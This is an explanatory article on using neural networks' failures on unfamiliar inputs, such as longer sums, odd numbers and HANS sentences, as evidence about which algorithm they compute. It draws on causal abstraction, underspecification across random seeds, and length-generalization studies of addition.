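# Out-of-distribution failure as evidence about which algorithm a neural network computes

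## What does it mean to say that a network computes an algorithm?

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple connected units, and it acquires its abilities from examples. Nobody writes down the steps it follows to turn a question into an answer, so an observer who sees a network add correctly may not know how it does so. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and philosophy have tried to find out partly by studying failures. They give a network problems that are longer, rarer or differently worded than the ones it learned from, and they treat the pattern of errors as evidence about the procedure inside. How much researchers can learn from the errors depends on what it means for a network to follow one procedure rather than another, and people disagree about that.

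### Functions and algorithms

A *function*, in the mathematical sense, is a mapping from inputs to outputs. Addition maps the pair (457, 268) to 725, however we work it out. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure for computing a function. The schoolbook algorithm for addition works through the digits from right to left: 7 and 8 make 15, so write 5 and carry 1; 5, 6 and the carried 1 make 12, so write 2 and carry 1; 4, 2 and the carried 1 make 7. Starting at 457 and counting up 268 times is a different algorithm for the same function, and so is looking up the answer in a large table.

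The standard way of relating the two comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that a machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels, using a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level, computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because a bill has to meet certain constraints, such as that the order of the goods must not change the total and that buying nothing must cost nothing. The middle level covers how the machine does this, including the notation for the numbers and the algorithm that works on it. The bottom level is the hardware. A child who adds from right to left and a register made of transistors may use the same algorithm on different hardware.

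The rest of this subject depends on another of Marr's observations, that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He had relied on this himself to compare two algorithms that he and Tomaso Poggio had proposed for stereo vision, the matching of the images from the two eyes. Both implemented the same computational theory, so nothing at the top level could separate them. Experiments on human perception counted against the first algorithm and in favour of the second.

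*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells a toy case from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A language has ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred possible sentences. One speaker knows what each name and predicate means and combines them, while another has memorized the meanings of all hundred sentences separately. The two are indistinguishable on those sentences. If both are then taught a new name through a single sentence, the speaker who combines meanings can immediately understand the name with the other nine predicates, but the speaker who memorized has no basis for doing so.

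Schoolbook addition is an example of what this literature calls a *symbolic description*, an account of a system as applying explicit rules to discrete symbols. Here the symbols are the digits and the carried 1. The question is when such a description is true of a network.

### Training and distribution

Each unit in a network takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights start out roughly random. To train the network on addition, an engineer gives it an addition problem, compares its output with the correct answer, and has a program adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This is repeated over many examples. The engineer chooses the examples and the layout of the units, but the adjustments determine the weights and therefore whatever procedure the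 network ends up following.

Suppose the training examples were sums of numbers with one to five digits, picked at random. A new sum of four-digit numbers is still *in-distribution* because it comes from the same range as the training examples, with the same frequencies. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it differs from the training examples in range, frequency or form. Eight-digit numbers differ in range. A batch of sums in which almost every column produces a carry differs in frequency, since only about half the columns do in random sums. Numbers spelled out in words differ in form.

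### Implementation as causal abstraction

A network that *implements* an algorithm must contain the algorithm's steps as well as match its answers, since the counting child and the carrying child give the same answers by different methods. The most precise account of implementation is *causal abstraction*, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* as a general theory for brains as well as machines. Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed system and a simpler model that holds when interventions on the detailed system have the effects that the simpler model predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a longer mathematical treatment, uses the example of an ordinary computer, where the detailed model describes hardware operating on bits of memory and the simpler one describes the assembly code, the elementary instructions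 that the hardware carries out.

Geiger and his co-authors use the example of a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the same relation holds within both pairs. If the pairs are two diamonds and two smiling faces, the answer is yes, because both pairs match. The answer is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one, because neither pair matches. If only one pair matches, the answer is no.

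A small circuit solves this. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. Gate B1 outputs 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 otherwise, and gate B2 does the same for A3 and A4. A last gate, C, compares B1 with B2 in the same way and outputs the answer.

The paper also contains a small network with hand-set weights that implements the circuit. Its first layer has two units for each pair of inputs. Together they measure the gap between the inputs, with both units at zero when the inputs are equal and one above zero when they differ. Later units take the difference between the two gaps and subtract 0.99 times their sum. If the result is zero or less, the output is 0, which means yes, and any output above 0 means no. Nothing in this network is labelled B1, but the first two units together encode its value, which is 1 when both are at zero and 0 when one is above zero.

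We can test that claim by intervening on the network. On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the first pair matches, the second does not, and the network answers no. We then run it again on the same input, but overwrite the first two units with the values they would have had if the first pair had been 1, 0. In the circuit, this forces B1 to 0 while B2 stays at 0, so C should change to yes. In the network, both gaps are now 1, so their difference is 0, the subtraction takes the result below zero, and the answer changes to yes. Researchers call this kind of swap an *interchange intervention*. If the network's answer matches the circuit's after every such swap, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network.

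In symbols, let *L* be the detailed system and *H* the simpler model. Let τ translate states of *L* into states of *H*, and let ω translate interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. The requirement is that, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and running the circuit with it.

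In networks that learn from examples, a variable rarely has its own group of units. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same-relation task, they found no group of units that stood for B1. They did find B1 after rotating the coordinates used to describe a layer's activity, which let a variable correspond to a direction spanning many units. The 2025 paper therefore defines implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, of which rotations are a relatively simple example. The choice of class matters because Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the definition becomes trivial if any translation is permitted.

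### Exact and approximate implementation

In an *exact implementation*, the system's internal causal steps match the algorithm's steps on every input in the algorithm's domain. In an *approximate implementation*, they match closely over some range of inputs and less closely outside it.

The hand-built network can serve for both, because its units will accept any numbers and not only zeros and ones:

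| Input | Gap in first pair | Gap in second pair | Output | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 1, 0, 0.001, 0 | 1 | 0.001 | about 0.008 | no | yes |

The network is always right on zeros and ones. In the last row neither pair matches, so the correct answer is yes, but the second gap is so small relative to the first that the network outputs no, as it would if the second gap were zero. The weights imply that this error occurs whenever both gaps are above zero and one is more than 199 times the other. So the same network implements the same-relation rule exactly if the domain is zeros and ones, but only approximately if it is all numbers.

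Researchers measure how well a trained network matches an algorithm by carrying out many interchange interventions on a sample of inputs and counting the share in which the two give the same output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, treat a score of 100 per cent as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate abstraction to that degree. The score is an average over whichever inputs the researchers used. A score of 95 per cent might reflect a few mismatches on every kind of input, or a perfect match on short inputs and none on long ones. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the network matches the algorithm on inputs outside the sample.

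Even when a network's answers are all correct, its internal steps may not closely match a proposed algorithm. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 until it made no mistakes. They then tested simple hypotheses about its steps, such as that it adds the first two numbers and then the third. Up to the fourth layer, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By the eleventh, only the complete sum was left. In between, every hypothesis with an intermediate step matched the network only part of the time. The best match among the partial sums was the hypothesis that it adds the first two numbers first. Only the hypothesis that the network has the total fitted perfectly at every layer, and it specifies no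 intermediate steps. Pîslar and her co-authors see a general trade-off, in which a hypothesis with more internal structure has more chances to be wrong.

Wrong answers support a much firmer inference than right ones. A network that implements an algorithm exactly must agree with it on every input in the domain, so one wrong answer on an input in the domain that the algorithm gets right rules out exact implementation. The network might still implement the algorithm approximately, but the theory gives limited guidance on this. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that a circuit fits almost perfectly, except on one pair of inputs where the network goes wrong. They say that, strictly speaking, the network implements a different circuit that includes this exception. They allow that the original circuit might still be the better explanation, perhaps because it is simpler, and note that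 philosophers of science have long argued over when an approximation explains better than a more accurate account.

### Why the matter is disputed

The argument over networks and symbols is older than today's language models. Its classic text is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued against connectionism, which proposed neural networks as models of the mind. They defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much like those a conventional computer program performs.

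Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could carry out symbolic operations. A VAX, a common computer of the period, is also a network in which excitation spreads among elements that switch at a threshold, yet it handles representations as an ordinary symbol-processing machine. One of the four options they left open to connectionists was to treat networks as a theory of implementation, that is, of how a brain might realize a Classical system. On that option, the psychological theory would be the symbolic one, because the algorithm and the representations it operates on make up the hypothesis about the mind. A description of the wiring would not replace that theory, just as a model of molecules does not replace geology.

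Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a Classical machine must explicitly contain the symbols that its rules operate on, but the rules themselves can be implicit. Engineers can wire a program permanently into a machine without storing a list of rules anywhere in it, so the rules need not be written down inside a network either. For addition, the symbols would be internal states that represent digits and carries, which is close to what researchers look for with interchange interventions.

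Russin and colleagues present the argument as a dilemma for connectionists. Either networks cannot combine ideas in the open-ended, systematic way people do, and so are poor models of the mind, or they can, and so merely implement a Classical system and offer nothing new. David Chalmers objected in 1993 that every network has the features that were supposed to make networks fail, so the argument would imply that even networks implementing Classical systems fail. Others, most notably Paul Smolensky, looked for a way for networks to have structure without implementing a Classical system.

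Trained networks seldom fit the yes-or-no view of implementation that much of this exchange assumes. Suppose a network adds flawlessly up to five digits, and interventions reveal internal states that behave like digits and carries. Its answers start to go wrong at eight digits and are useless at twenty. Schoolbook addition has no upper limit on length, so the network does not implement it exactly. We could restrict the domain to five digits and say that the network implements addition exactly over that range, but restricting domains this way can make almost any procedure fit almost anything. On the other hand, a cash register with room for eight digits also goes wrong on a nine-digit total, and few people would conclude that it had never been adding. Is the network an imperfect implementation of schoolbook addition, or does it implement some other procedure that resembles addition only on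 short sums?

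## Why does good performance on familiar inputs leave the algorithm open?

If a network correctly adds every five-digit sum we give it, we still can't tell which algorithm it uses. Different functions can agree on all the inputs we tested, and different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, addition can be done by counting up or by adding digits and carrying.

Further testing narrows down which function a device computes but never settles it, because addition has infinitely many inputs and any test covers finitely many. Even checking every sum would not tell us which algorithm the device uses. In practice, the limits of real devices help. If a counting device has time for only 10,000 steps, it fails on 5 + 20,000 but gets 9,999,999,999 + 1 right in a single step. A device that adds column by column within the same limit gets both right. Under the limit, the two devices compute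 different functions, so we can tell them apart by their answers. This is one way someone who sees only answers can use Marr's point that different algorithms fail differently.

### Copying even numbers

In *Relations between Variables*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2003) lists four binary numbers, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself as the correct output, and asks what output should go with 1111. The people he has asked say 1111. But 1110 is also "perfectly consistent with the data", because every number in the list ends in 0. The examples fit "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and end in 0" equally well. The two rules give different outputs only for odd numbers, which end in 1 in binary, and the list contains none. Saul Kripke raised the same difficulty for human arithmetic with his invented operation "quus".

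Some networks follow the rule about ending in 0, though people may find it perverse. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives typical outputs from a multilayer perceptron trained on a similar list of even numbers. A multilayer perceptron is a network whose units are arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. The table compares some of these outputs with the two rules.

| Input | Network's typical output | "Copy the number" | "Copy the other digits and end in 0" |
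|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 | 0010 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 | 1000 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1110 | 1111 | 1110 |
| 1101 | 1110 | 1101 | 1100 |

The network handles a new even number correctly, which is all that an ordinary test would check. On three of the four odd numbers, its outputs match the rule about ending in 0. The output for 1101 fits neither rule. If that entry isn't a misprint, the network computes some third function that we hadn't considered.

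The way these networks learn explains most of this. Training changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The input unit for the last digit is always 0 during training, so the connections leading out of it never change. The output unit for the last digit has a target of 0 on every example, so training pushes it towards 0 whatever the other digits are. Marcus found that adding hidden layers or hidden units made no difference.

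Changing the input format can change whether a network copies odd numbers correctly. Suppose the network has one input unit that takes the number's whole value, so that 1110 arrives as 14, and one output unit. If the output is just the input multiplied by a weight, then training on even numbers pushes the weight to 1, and a weight of 1 copies odd numbers too. Marcus rejects both the claim that multilayer perceptrons cannot represent rules and the claim that they always do, because the answer depends partly on how a model encodes its inputs. Similarly, *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) observes that, with some encodings and training procedures, a learner that must judge words containing letters that never appeared in training has no basis for telling two such words apart. So the failure on odd numbers shows which function this network computes when it receives numbers as separate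 digits, but it doesn't show that networks in general cannot learn to copy.

### The truncated adder

Addition is a less artificial example, because the wrong rule approximates the right one and takes less computation. A hypothetical device, the *truncated adder*, adds column by column but computes the carry into each column from only the three columns to its right, as if nothing carried into the furthest of them.

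How often it goes wrong depends on how often carries travel. A column contains two digits, and if the digits are random, all 100 possible pairs are equally likely:

- In 45 pairs the digits add up to 10 or more, so the column starts a carry. The probability is 0.45.
- In 10 pairs they add up to exactly 9. Such a column starts no carry of its own but passes on any carry that arrives. The probability is 0.10.
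- In the other 45 pairs they add up to 8 or less, and a carry that arrives stops there.

The truncated adder errs only when a carry must pass through three or more columns. That requires one column that starts a carry and then three columns in a row, moving left, that each add up to 9. For any given set of four neighbouring columns, the probability is

$$0.45 \times 0.10^3 = 0.00045$$

A ten-digit sum has seven places where such a run can begin, so the probability of an error is about 7 × 0.00045, or 0.00315. The truncated adder therefore gets about 99.7 per cent of random ten-digit sums right. A hundred-digit sum has 97 such places, and the probability that no run begins at any of them is about 0.99955⁹⁷, or roughly 96 per cent. At a thousand digits, accuracy falls to about 64 per cent. Accuracy falls because longer sums have more places where a long carry can begin, even though the procedure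 stays the same.

At the other extreme, the device never makes a mistake on numbers of up to three digits, because they have at most three columns to look at. Someone who tested it only on those numbers could not tell it from a schoolbook adder by its answers.

Given 9999999999 + 1, the device outputs 9999990000 instead of 10000000000. In the rightmost column it adds 9 and 1, writes 0 and starts a carry. The next three columns are close enough for the device to detect that carry, so it writes 0 in each of them. For the fifth column from the right, it checks only columns of 9 + 0. None of them starts a carry, so the device adds none and writes 9, and it does the same in every remaining column.

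Engineers have built devices like this on purpose, to avoid waiting for carries to travel. Intel's patent *Method and apparatus for speculative addition using a limited carry* describes an eight-bit binary adder in which the carry out of each of the upper positions depends only on that position and the three before it. Binary carries travel further than decimal ones, since each column passes on an incoming carry half the time. But with a limit of 16 columns, the chance of a carry passing through them all is only 0.0015 per cent. *An Accurate and Efficient Method to Calculate the Error Statistics* (2017) describes a family of approximate adders, including the Almost Correct Adder, that rely on long carry chains being rare in random inputs. Researchers have since reported that some language models use procedures that look too few digits ahead for a carry, although nobody designed them to do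 so.

### What a failure adds

The truncated adder gets about 99.7 per cent of random ten-digit sums right. So does a full schoolbook adder that makes errors at random on 0.3 per cent of sums, whatever the digits. In practice, therefore, the two cannot be told apart by their accuracy on such sums.

Ten sums with long carries can distinguish the truncated adder from the slipping adder. The truncated adder gets none of them right, while the slipping adder gets all ten right with probability 0.997 to the power of 10, or about 0.97. We learn much more from these ten sums than from thousands of random ones because we chose sums on which the two adders should perform differently.

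The general rule is that a failure counts against a hypothesis in proportion to how much better a rival predicted it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let *H*₁ and *H*₂ be two hypotheses about the device, *E* the result of a test, and *A* the background assumptions that both hypotheses share. Then

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E, A)}{P(H_2 \mid E, A)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1, A)}{P(E \mid H_2, A)} \times \frac{P(H_1 \mid A)}{P(H_2 \mid A)}$$

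The last fraction gives the odds before the test. The fraction before it, the *likelihood ratio*, compares how probable the result was under each hypothesis. Suppose we initially think the slipping adder is 100 times more probable than the truncated one, and the device then fails on a single long-carry sum. The truncated adder was certain to fail on it, and the slipping adder had a 0.003 probability of failing, so the likelihood ratio is about 333. The odds are now a little over 3 to 1 in favour of the truncated adder. A second such failure raises them to about 1,100 to 1.

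The formula doesn't depend on whether the inputs were familiar, and errors on familiar inputs can be just as informative if we look at which sums went wrong. In a thousand random ten-digit sums, each device makes about three errors. All of the truncated adder's errors fall on sums with long carries. The slipping adder's errors are unrelated to carries, so only about 3 in 1,000 of them fall on such sums. One error on a long-carry sum therefore favours the truncated adder by about 300 to 1, even though the sum came up by chance in an ordinary test. An error on a sum without a long carry rules out the truncated adder.

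Repeating a sum also helps distinguish the truncated adder from the slipping one. *Variable latency speculative addition*, a paper on circuit design, describes a fast adder that is wrong "deterministically" on a very small fraction of inputs. The truncated adder behaves the same way, so it repeats its mistake when given the same sum again, whereas the slipping adder will almost certainly get the answer right the second time. The advantage of an out-of-distribution test is therefore mostly that it supplies more sums with long carries. Only about one in 320 random ten-digit sums contains a long carry, but a tester who suspects a problem with carries can write down ten such sums in a minute.

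### Memory, precision and input format

A hypothesis about the algorithm predicts the network's outputs only in combination with the auxiliary assumptions in *A*. "The network uses schoolbook addition" predicts nothing about 9999999999 + 1 until we add that the network has room for ten digits, keeps all of them accurately and receives them in a form it can use. If the network fails, one of these assumptions may be false rather than the hypothesis about the algorithm.

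Four hypothetical devices all do well on random six-digit sums. Two are the truncated adder and the slipping adder. The other two use the schoolbook procedure without slips, but one has room for only eight digits and the other rounds every number to seven significant digits. The table gives their results on random six-digit sums and on two longer problems.

| Device | Random six-digit sums | 9,999,999,999 + 1 | 1,111,111,111 + 2,222,222,222 |
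|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated adder | about 99.9% right | wrong | right |
| Slipping adder | 99.7% right | almost always right | almost always right |
| Room for eight digits | all right | wrong | wrong |
| Rounds to seven digits | all right | right, by luck | wrong |

If we had tried only the long-carry sum, we could have mistaken a shortage of memory for a truncated rule. The other long sum serves as a control. It has no carries, so a device that fails on it has some trouble with long numbers that is unrelated to carrying. The rounding device shows that a correct answer can also mislead. It rounds 9,999,999,999 up to 10,000,000,000 before adding, then loses the 1 to rounding, and the two errors cancel to give the right answer.

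Any wrong answer in the table still rules out exact implementation. Deciding what the device does instead requires a rival hypothesis, explicit assumptions about the device's limits, and at least one test for which the hypotheses predict different results. Those assumptions should include the input format, as Marcus's network shows. The hypothesis that the network copies numbers predicts success on odd numbers if each number is encoded as a single value, but it predicts nothing definite about a digit whose input unit was never active in training.

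### A hundred copies of one network

So far the rival functions have been ones that people wrote down. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) examined whether ordinary training produces such rivals from realistic data. The researchers made 100 identical copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and added a small new output layer with random starting weights to each. They then trained each copy further on the same task, a process known as *fine-tuning*. The copies differed only in the new layer's starting weights and in the order of the training examples.

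The task was to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On ordinary test examples from the MNLI dataset, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They also tended to make the same mistakes. Two copies gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples on average, and on 526 of the 9,815 examples every copy was wrong.

McCoy and his co-authors then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose crude strategies, such as answering "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This strategy usually gives the right answer in MNLI, but it fails on a pair such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. On pairs in which a phrase such as "behind the manager" separates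 the subject from its verb, it ranged from 4 to 76 per cent.

HANS accepts only two answers, so on the swapped pairs a copy that guessed would score about 50 per cent, while a copy that relied entirely on shared words would score 0. By the likelihood rule, the average score of 19 per cent favours the shared-word strategy strongly over guessing. Even the best score, 66 per cent, is only modestly better than guessing, so the best copies had not reliably learned to tell subjects from objects either. On passive sentences, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" followed by "The student stopped the doctor", no copy scored above 4 per cent.

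McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights give about equally low error in training, and that small accidents, such as the order of the examples, decide which setting a copy reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues gives some support to this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts their finding that the copies that did well on these HANS examples and those that did badly occupy separate basins, which are regions of low error in the space of possible weights. Sorting the copies by basin gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by score.

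### Underspecification

A year later, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this was a general condition of machine learning. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If the procedure selects only for performance on such data, its choice among these predictors is arbitrary with respect to their other properties.

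Their simplest illustration has no neural network in it. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average number of days *D* for which they stay infectious. In the early weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

Early case counts show only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2 days. The two versions fit the early data equally well. But when both are run forward, the model with the longer infectious period has about 30 per cent of the population infected at the peak, and the other has under 5 per cent.

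The team then retrained real systems while changing only the random seed, the number that determines the arbitrary choices in training. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on the usual test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of such photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its score on altered ones. The standard deviation varied greatly with the kind of alteration, and was only 0.3 points on brightened photographs.

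D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS experiment with a larger version of BERT. They trained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each of them 20 times. The HANS scores again varied widely, while the ordinary scores stayed within about a point of each other. The seeds used in the original training and in fine-tuning both mattered. They concluded that a result on this kind of test applies to one particular trained model, and that claims about an architecture or a learning method require results from several seeds.

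Varying the seed also helps to explain why a failure occurred. Sometimes the wrong rule works well on the training data. In one case the team cites, a classifier for skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones, and the marks improved its predictions on the data it had. Copies of such a system trained with different seeds should all fail in the same way. If the copies disagree, the data didn't determine the rule. But copies can also fail in the same way when the data don't determine the rule. Marcus's even numbers are consistent with any rule for odd numbers, yet his networks typically learn to give answers ending in 0 because of how they learn. When every copy fails in the same way, the cause may therefore be the data, the learning method or both.

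### Evidence from newer models

BERT and ResNet-50 are old and small by current standards, but the effect also appears in recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a language model that transcribes speech six times, each with a different random seed, on 460 hours of clear recordings of people reading aloud. The share of words the six copies got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on similarly clear held-out recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. The copy that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice.

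When Ginjala and colleagues trained on 960 hours of speech that included more difficult recordings, the seed had less effect on the differences in error rates between groups of speakers, although it still had some. Quantity alone does not explain the improvement, since the seed had mattered more with 460 hours of clear speech than with 100. The result fits McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that training sets covering more kinds of sentence would leave fewer wrong rules available. But six seeds were too few to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

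Other results suggest that seeds matter less for larger language models and for broad measures of ability. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared how copies of a model predict the next word or part of a word. The copies' predictions diverged partway through training, then became more alike again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. Copies agreed less on rare words than on common ones. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs at several model sizes, found that accuracy on standard tasks was mostly consistent across seeds, except in two outlier runs. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested whether three copies of a model prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Most results did not depend strongly on the seed, and the exceptions tended to be constructions that the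 models handled poorly.

None of these three studies repeats the BERT comparison, which tested copies with matching scores on ordinary inputs on problems that a particular wrong rule would get wrong. The studies give some reason to doubt that two large models trained alike will differ wildly in general, but the models could still differ on rare inputs, which is also where the truncated adder differs from a real one.

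Copies trained with different random seeds don't always get similar scores even on ordinary tests. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that accuracy on COPA, a small test of reasoning about causes and effects, had a variance of 12.83 across five seeds, a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Some of this kind of variation depends on which questions happen to be in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. Test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that the copies' true accuracy, over all the examples the test could have included, had a standard deviation of only 0.21. For the larger version the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences in accuracy.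 A tester therefore has to rule out chance before interpreting a gap of a point or two between copies, but a range from 0 to 66 per cent on one type of sentence is far too wide to come from the choice of questions.

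## What happens when networks trained on short sums are given longer ones?

Schoolbook addition works the same way in the twentieth column as in the second, so anyone who has learned it from short sums can do long ones. A network that can do the same shows *length generalization*, which means it performs correctly on inputs longer than any in its training. One early study found networks that behaved much like the truncated adder.

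### The Neural GPU

Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU in 2015 as a network designed to learn algorithms. It passes its input through the same few layers once for every symbol, so a longer problem gets more steps. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained Neural GPUs on 20-digit numbers and tested them on much longer ones. The successful models got more than 99 per cent of random sums right, where even one wrong digit in a hundred-digit answer counted as an error.

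The same models failed when a carry had to pass through many digits. In decimal addition, most became unreliable once a carry ran for more than six digits. Random tests were unlikely to reveal this, because fewer than one random hundred-digit sum in 20,000 contains a carry that runs for seven columns or more. Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the length of the training numbers. The models then usually handled a carry of 20 digits, but not one of 30.

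Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder with 1,121 seeds and recorded the carry length at which each model's error rate passed 50 per cent. For 94 per cent of the models, it was between 7 and 9 digits. Almost all the others handled carries of at least 33 digits, and the best one reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a model that could carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts.

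A model that made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of random hundred-digit multiplications could get 2 × 2 right but fail when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One model failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits when they were padded with zeros. Models with different seeds failed on different zero-padded problems, but all of them failed on long carries, which suggests that the trouble with carries is common to the whole method.

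### Transformers trained on forty digits

Most later work uses transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer produces its output one *token* at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or, here, a digit. It computes each token from all the earlier ones in a fixed number of layers. Before 2024, the best transformers could add numbers about one and a half times as long as those they were trained on.

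Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, got a transformer to add numbers two and a half times as long as the longest it was trained on. They trained it on 30 million sums of numbers with 1 to 40 digits. They wrote the numbers backwards, so the model produced the units digit first, and put a letter beside each digit to mark which digits have the same place value. With the letters alone, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. They also chose a position encoding suited to longer inputs. In the best of ten runs, the model got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right.

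All ten runs used the same examples in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Every run reached almost zero error in training and solved new sums within the training range perfectly. But at 100 digits, accuracy varied widely, and two runs got almost nothing right. The team then combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the data. Changing the order alone could make a large difference, although some starting weights did well with every order. McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in a hundred copies of BERT, but in addition every question has one correct answer and a known algorithm for reaching it.

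The length of the training numbers mattered too. Models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits did not generalize to longer ones, while those trained on up to 20 digits reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. Someone who had trained models only on numbers of up to 20 digits might have concluded that transformers barely generalize to longer sums. Making the model about ten times larger did not reliably help. A model one-fifth of the original size got 80 per cent of hundred-digit sums right, more than the largest model did.

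The errors looked more like the slipping adder's than the truncated adder's. Excluding the two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90 per cent of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and errors were about as common with a carry as without one. But the test sums were random, so very few had long carries, and we can conclude little about those that did.

### Marking each digit's place

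McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that transformers were failing to track each digit's column. An *embedding* is the list of numbers that represents a token, or its position, inside a network. Their *Abacus embeddings* give every digit an extra embedding that marks its place within its own number. The units digits of both numbers and of the answer share one mark, the tens digits share the next, and so on. In training, the marks start from a random value between 1 and 100, so training covers high marks even though the numbers are short.

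The models were trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and tested on numbers of up to 100. On problems beyond the training range, transformers with the new marks averaged 92.9 per cent accuracy. Feeding the input back in at every layer and reusing layers in a loop raised this to 99.1 per cent. These figures are means over three runs, whereas the forty-digit study reported its best run out of ten. Five more models, also trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, all scored 95 per cent or more on sums of up to 120 digits.

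McLeish and colleagues compared models that had the same layers and training data but encoded positions differently. Changing the encoding removed much of the failure on longer sums. The comparison tested one auxiliary assumption, that the network receives the digits in a form it can use. So when a transformer with ordinary position encodings fails at 50 digits, we cannot conclude that transformers are unable to learn a procedure for long addition.

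The new models also have a limit set by their designers, like the cash register with room for only eight digits. Training covers marks only up to a maximum, so the length of sum a model can handle depends on the range of starting values. When the team restricted that range to 25, 50 or 75, the models could not handle sums as long.

High scores on these longer sums don't show which algorithm a network computes either. The truncated adder would get about 95 per cent of random 120-digit sums right, nearly matching those five models.

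Abacus embeddings were less useful for sorting than for addition. When McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of numbers, the embeddings raised accuracy on longer numbers from 55 per cent with an existing method to 69 per cent, but lowered accuracy on longer lists from 21 to 10 per cent.

### Learning length from a related task

A network can also learn to add longer numbers without any change to how it encodes positions. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sums of up to 16 digits, written backwards. Models trained only on these sums did not generalize to longer ones. The team then kept the sums to 16 digits but also trained the same kind of model on two additional tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits. One was to add each column and ignore the carries, and the other was to mark where carries occur. These models could do sums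 longer than 16 digits, often up to the length they could handle on the additional tasks.

Training on long inputs was not enough by itself, because models that learned only to copy the first number as their additional task did not learn to add longer numbers. Training on related tasks didn't always work either. Across five seeds with identical data, some models could add longer numbers and others couldn't, and accuracy on 17 to 32 digits rose and fell sharply during training.

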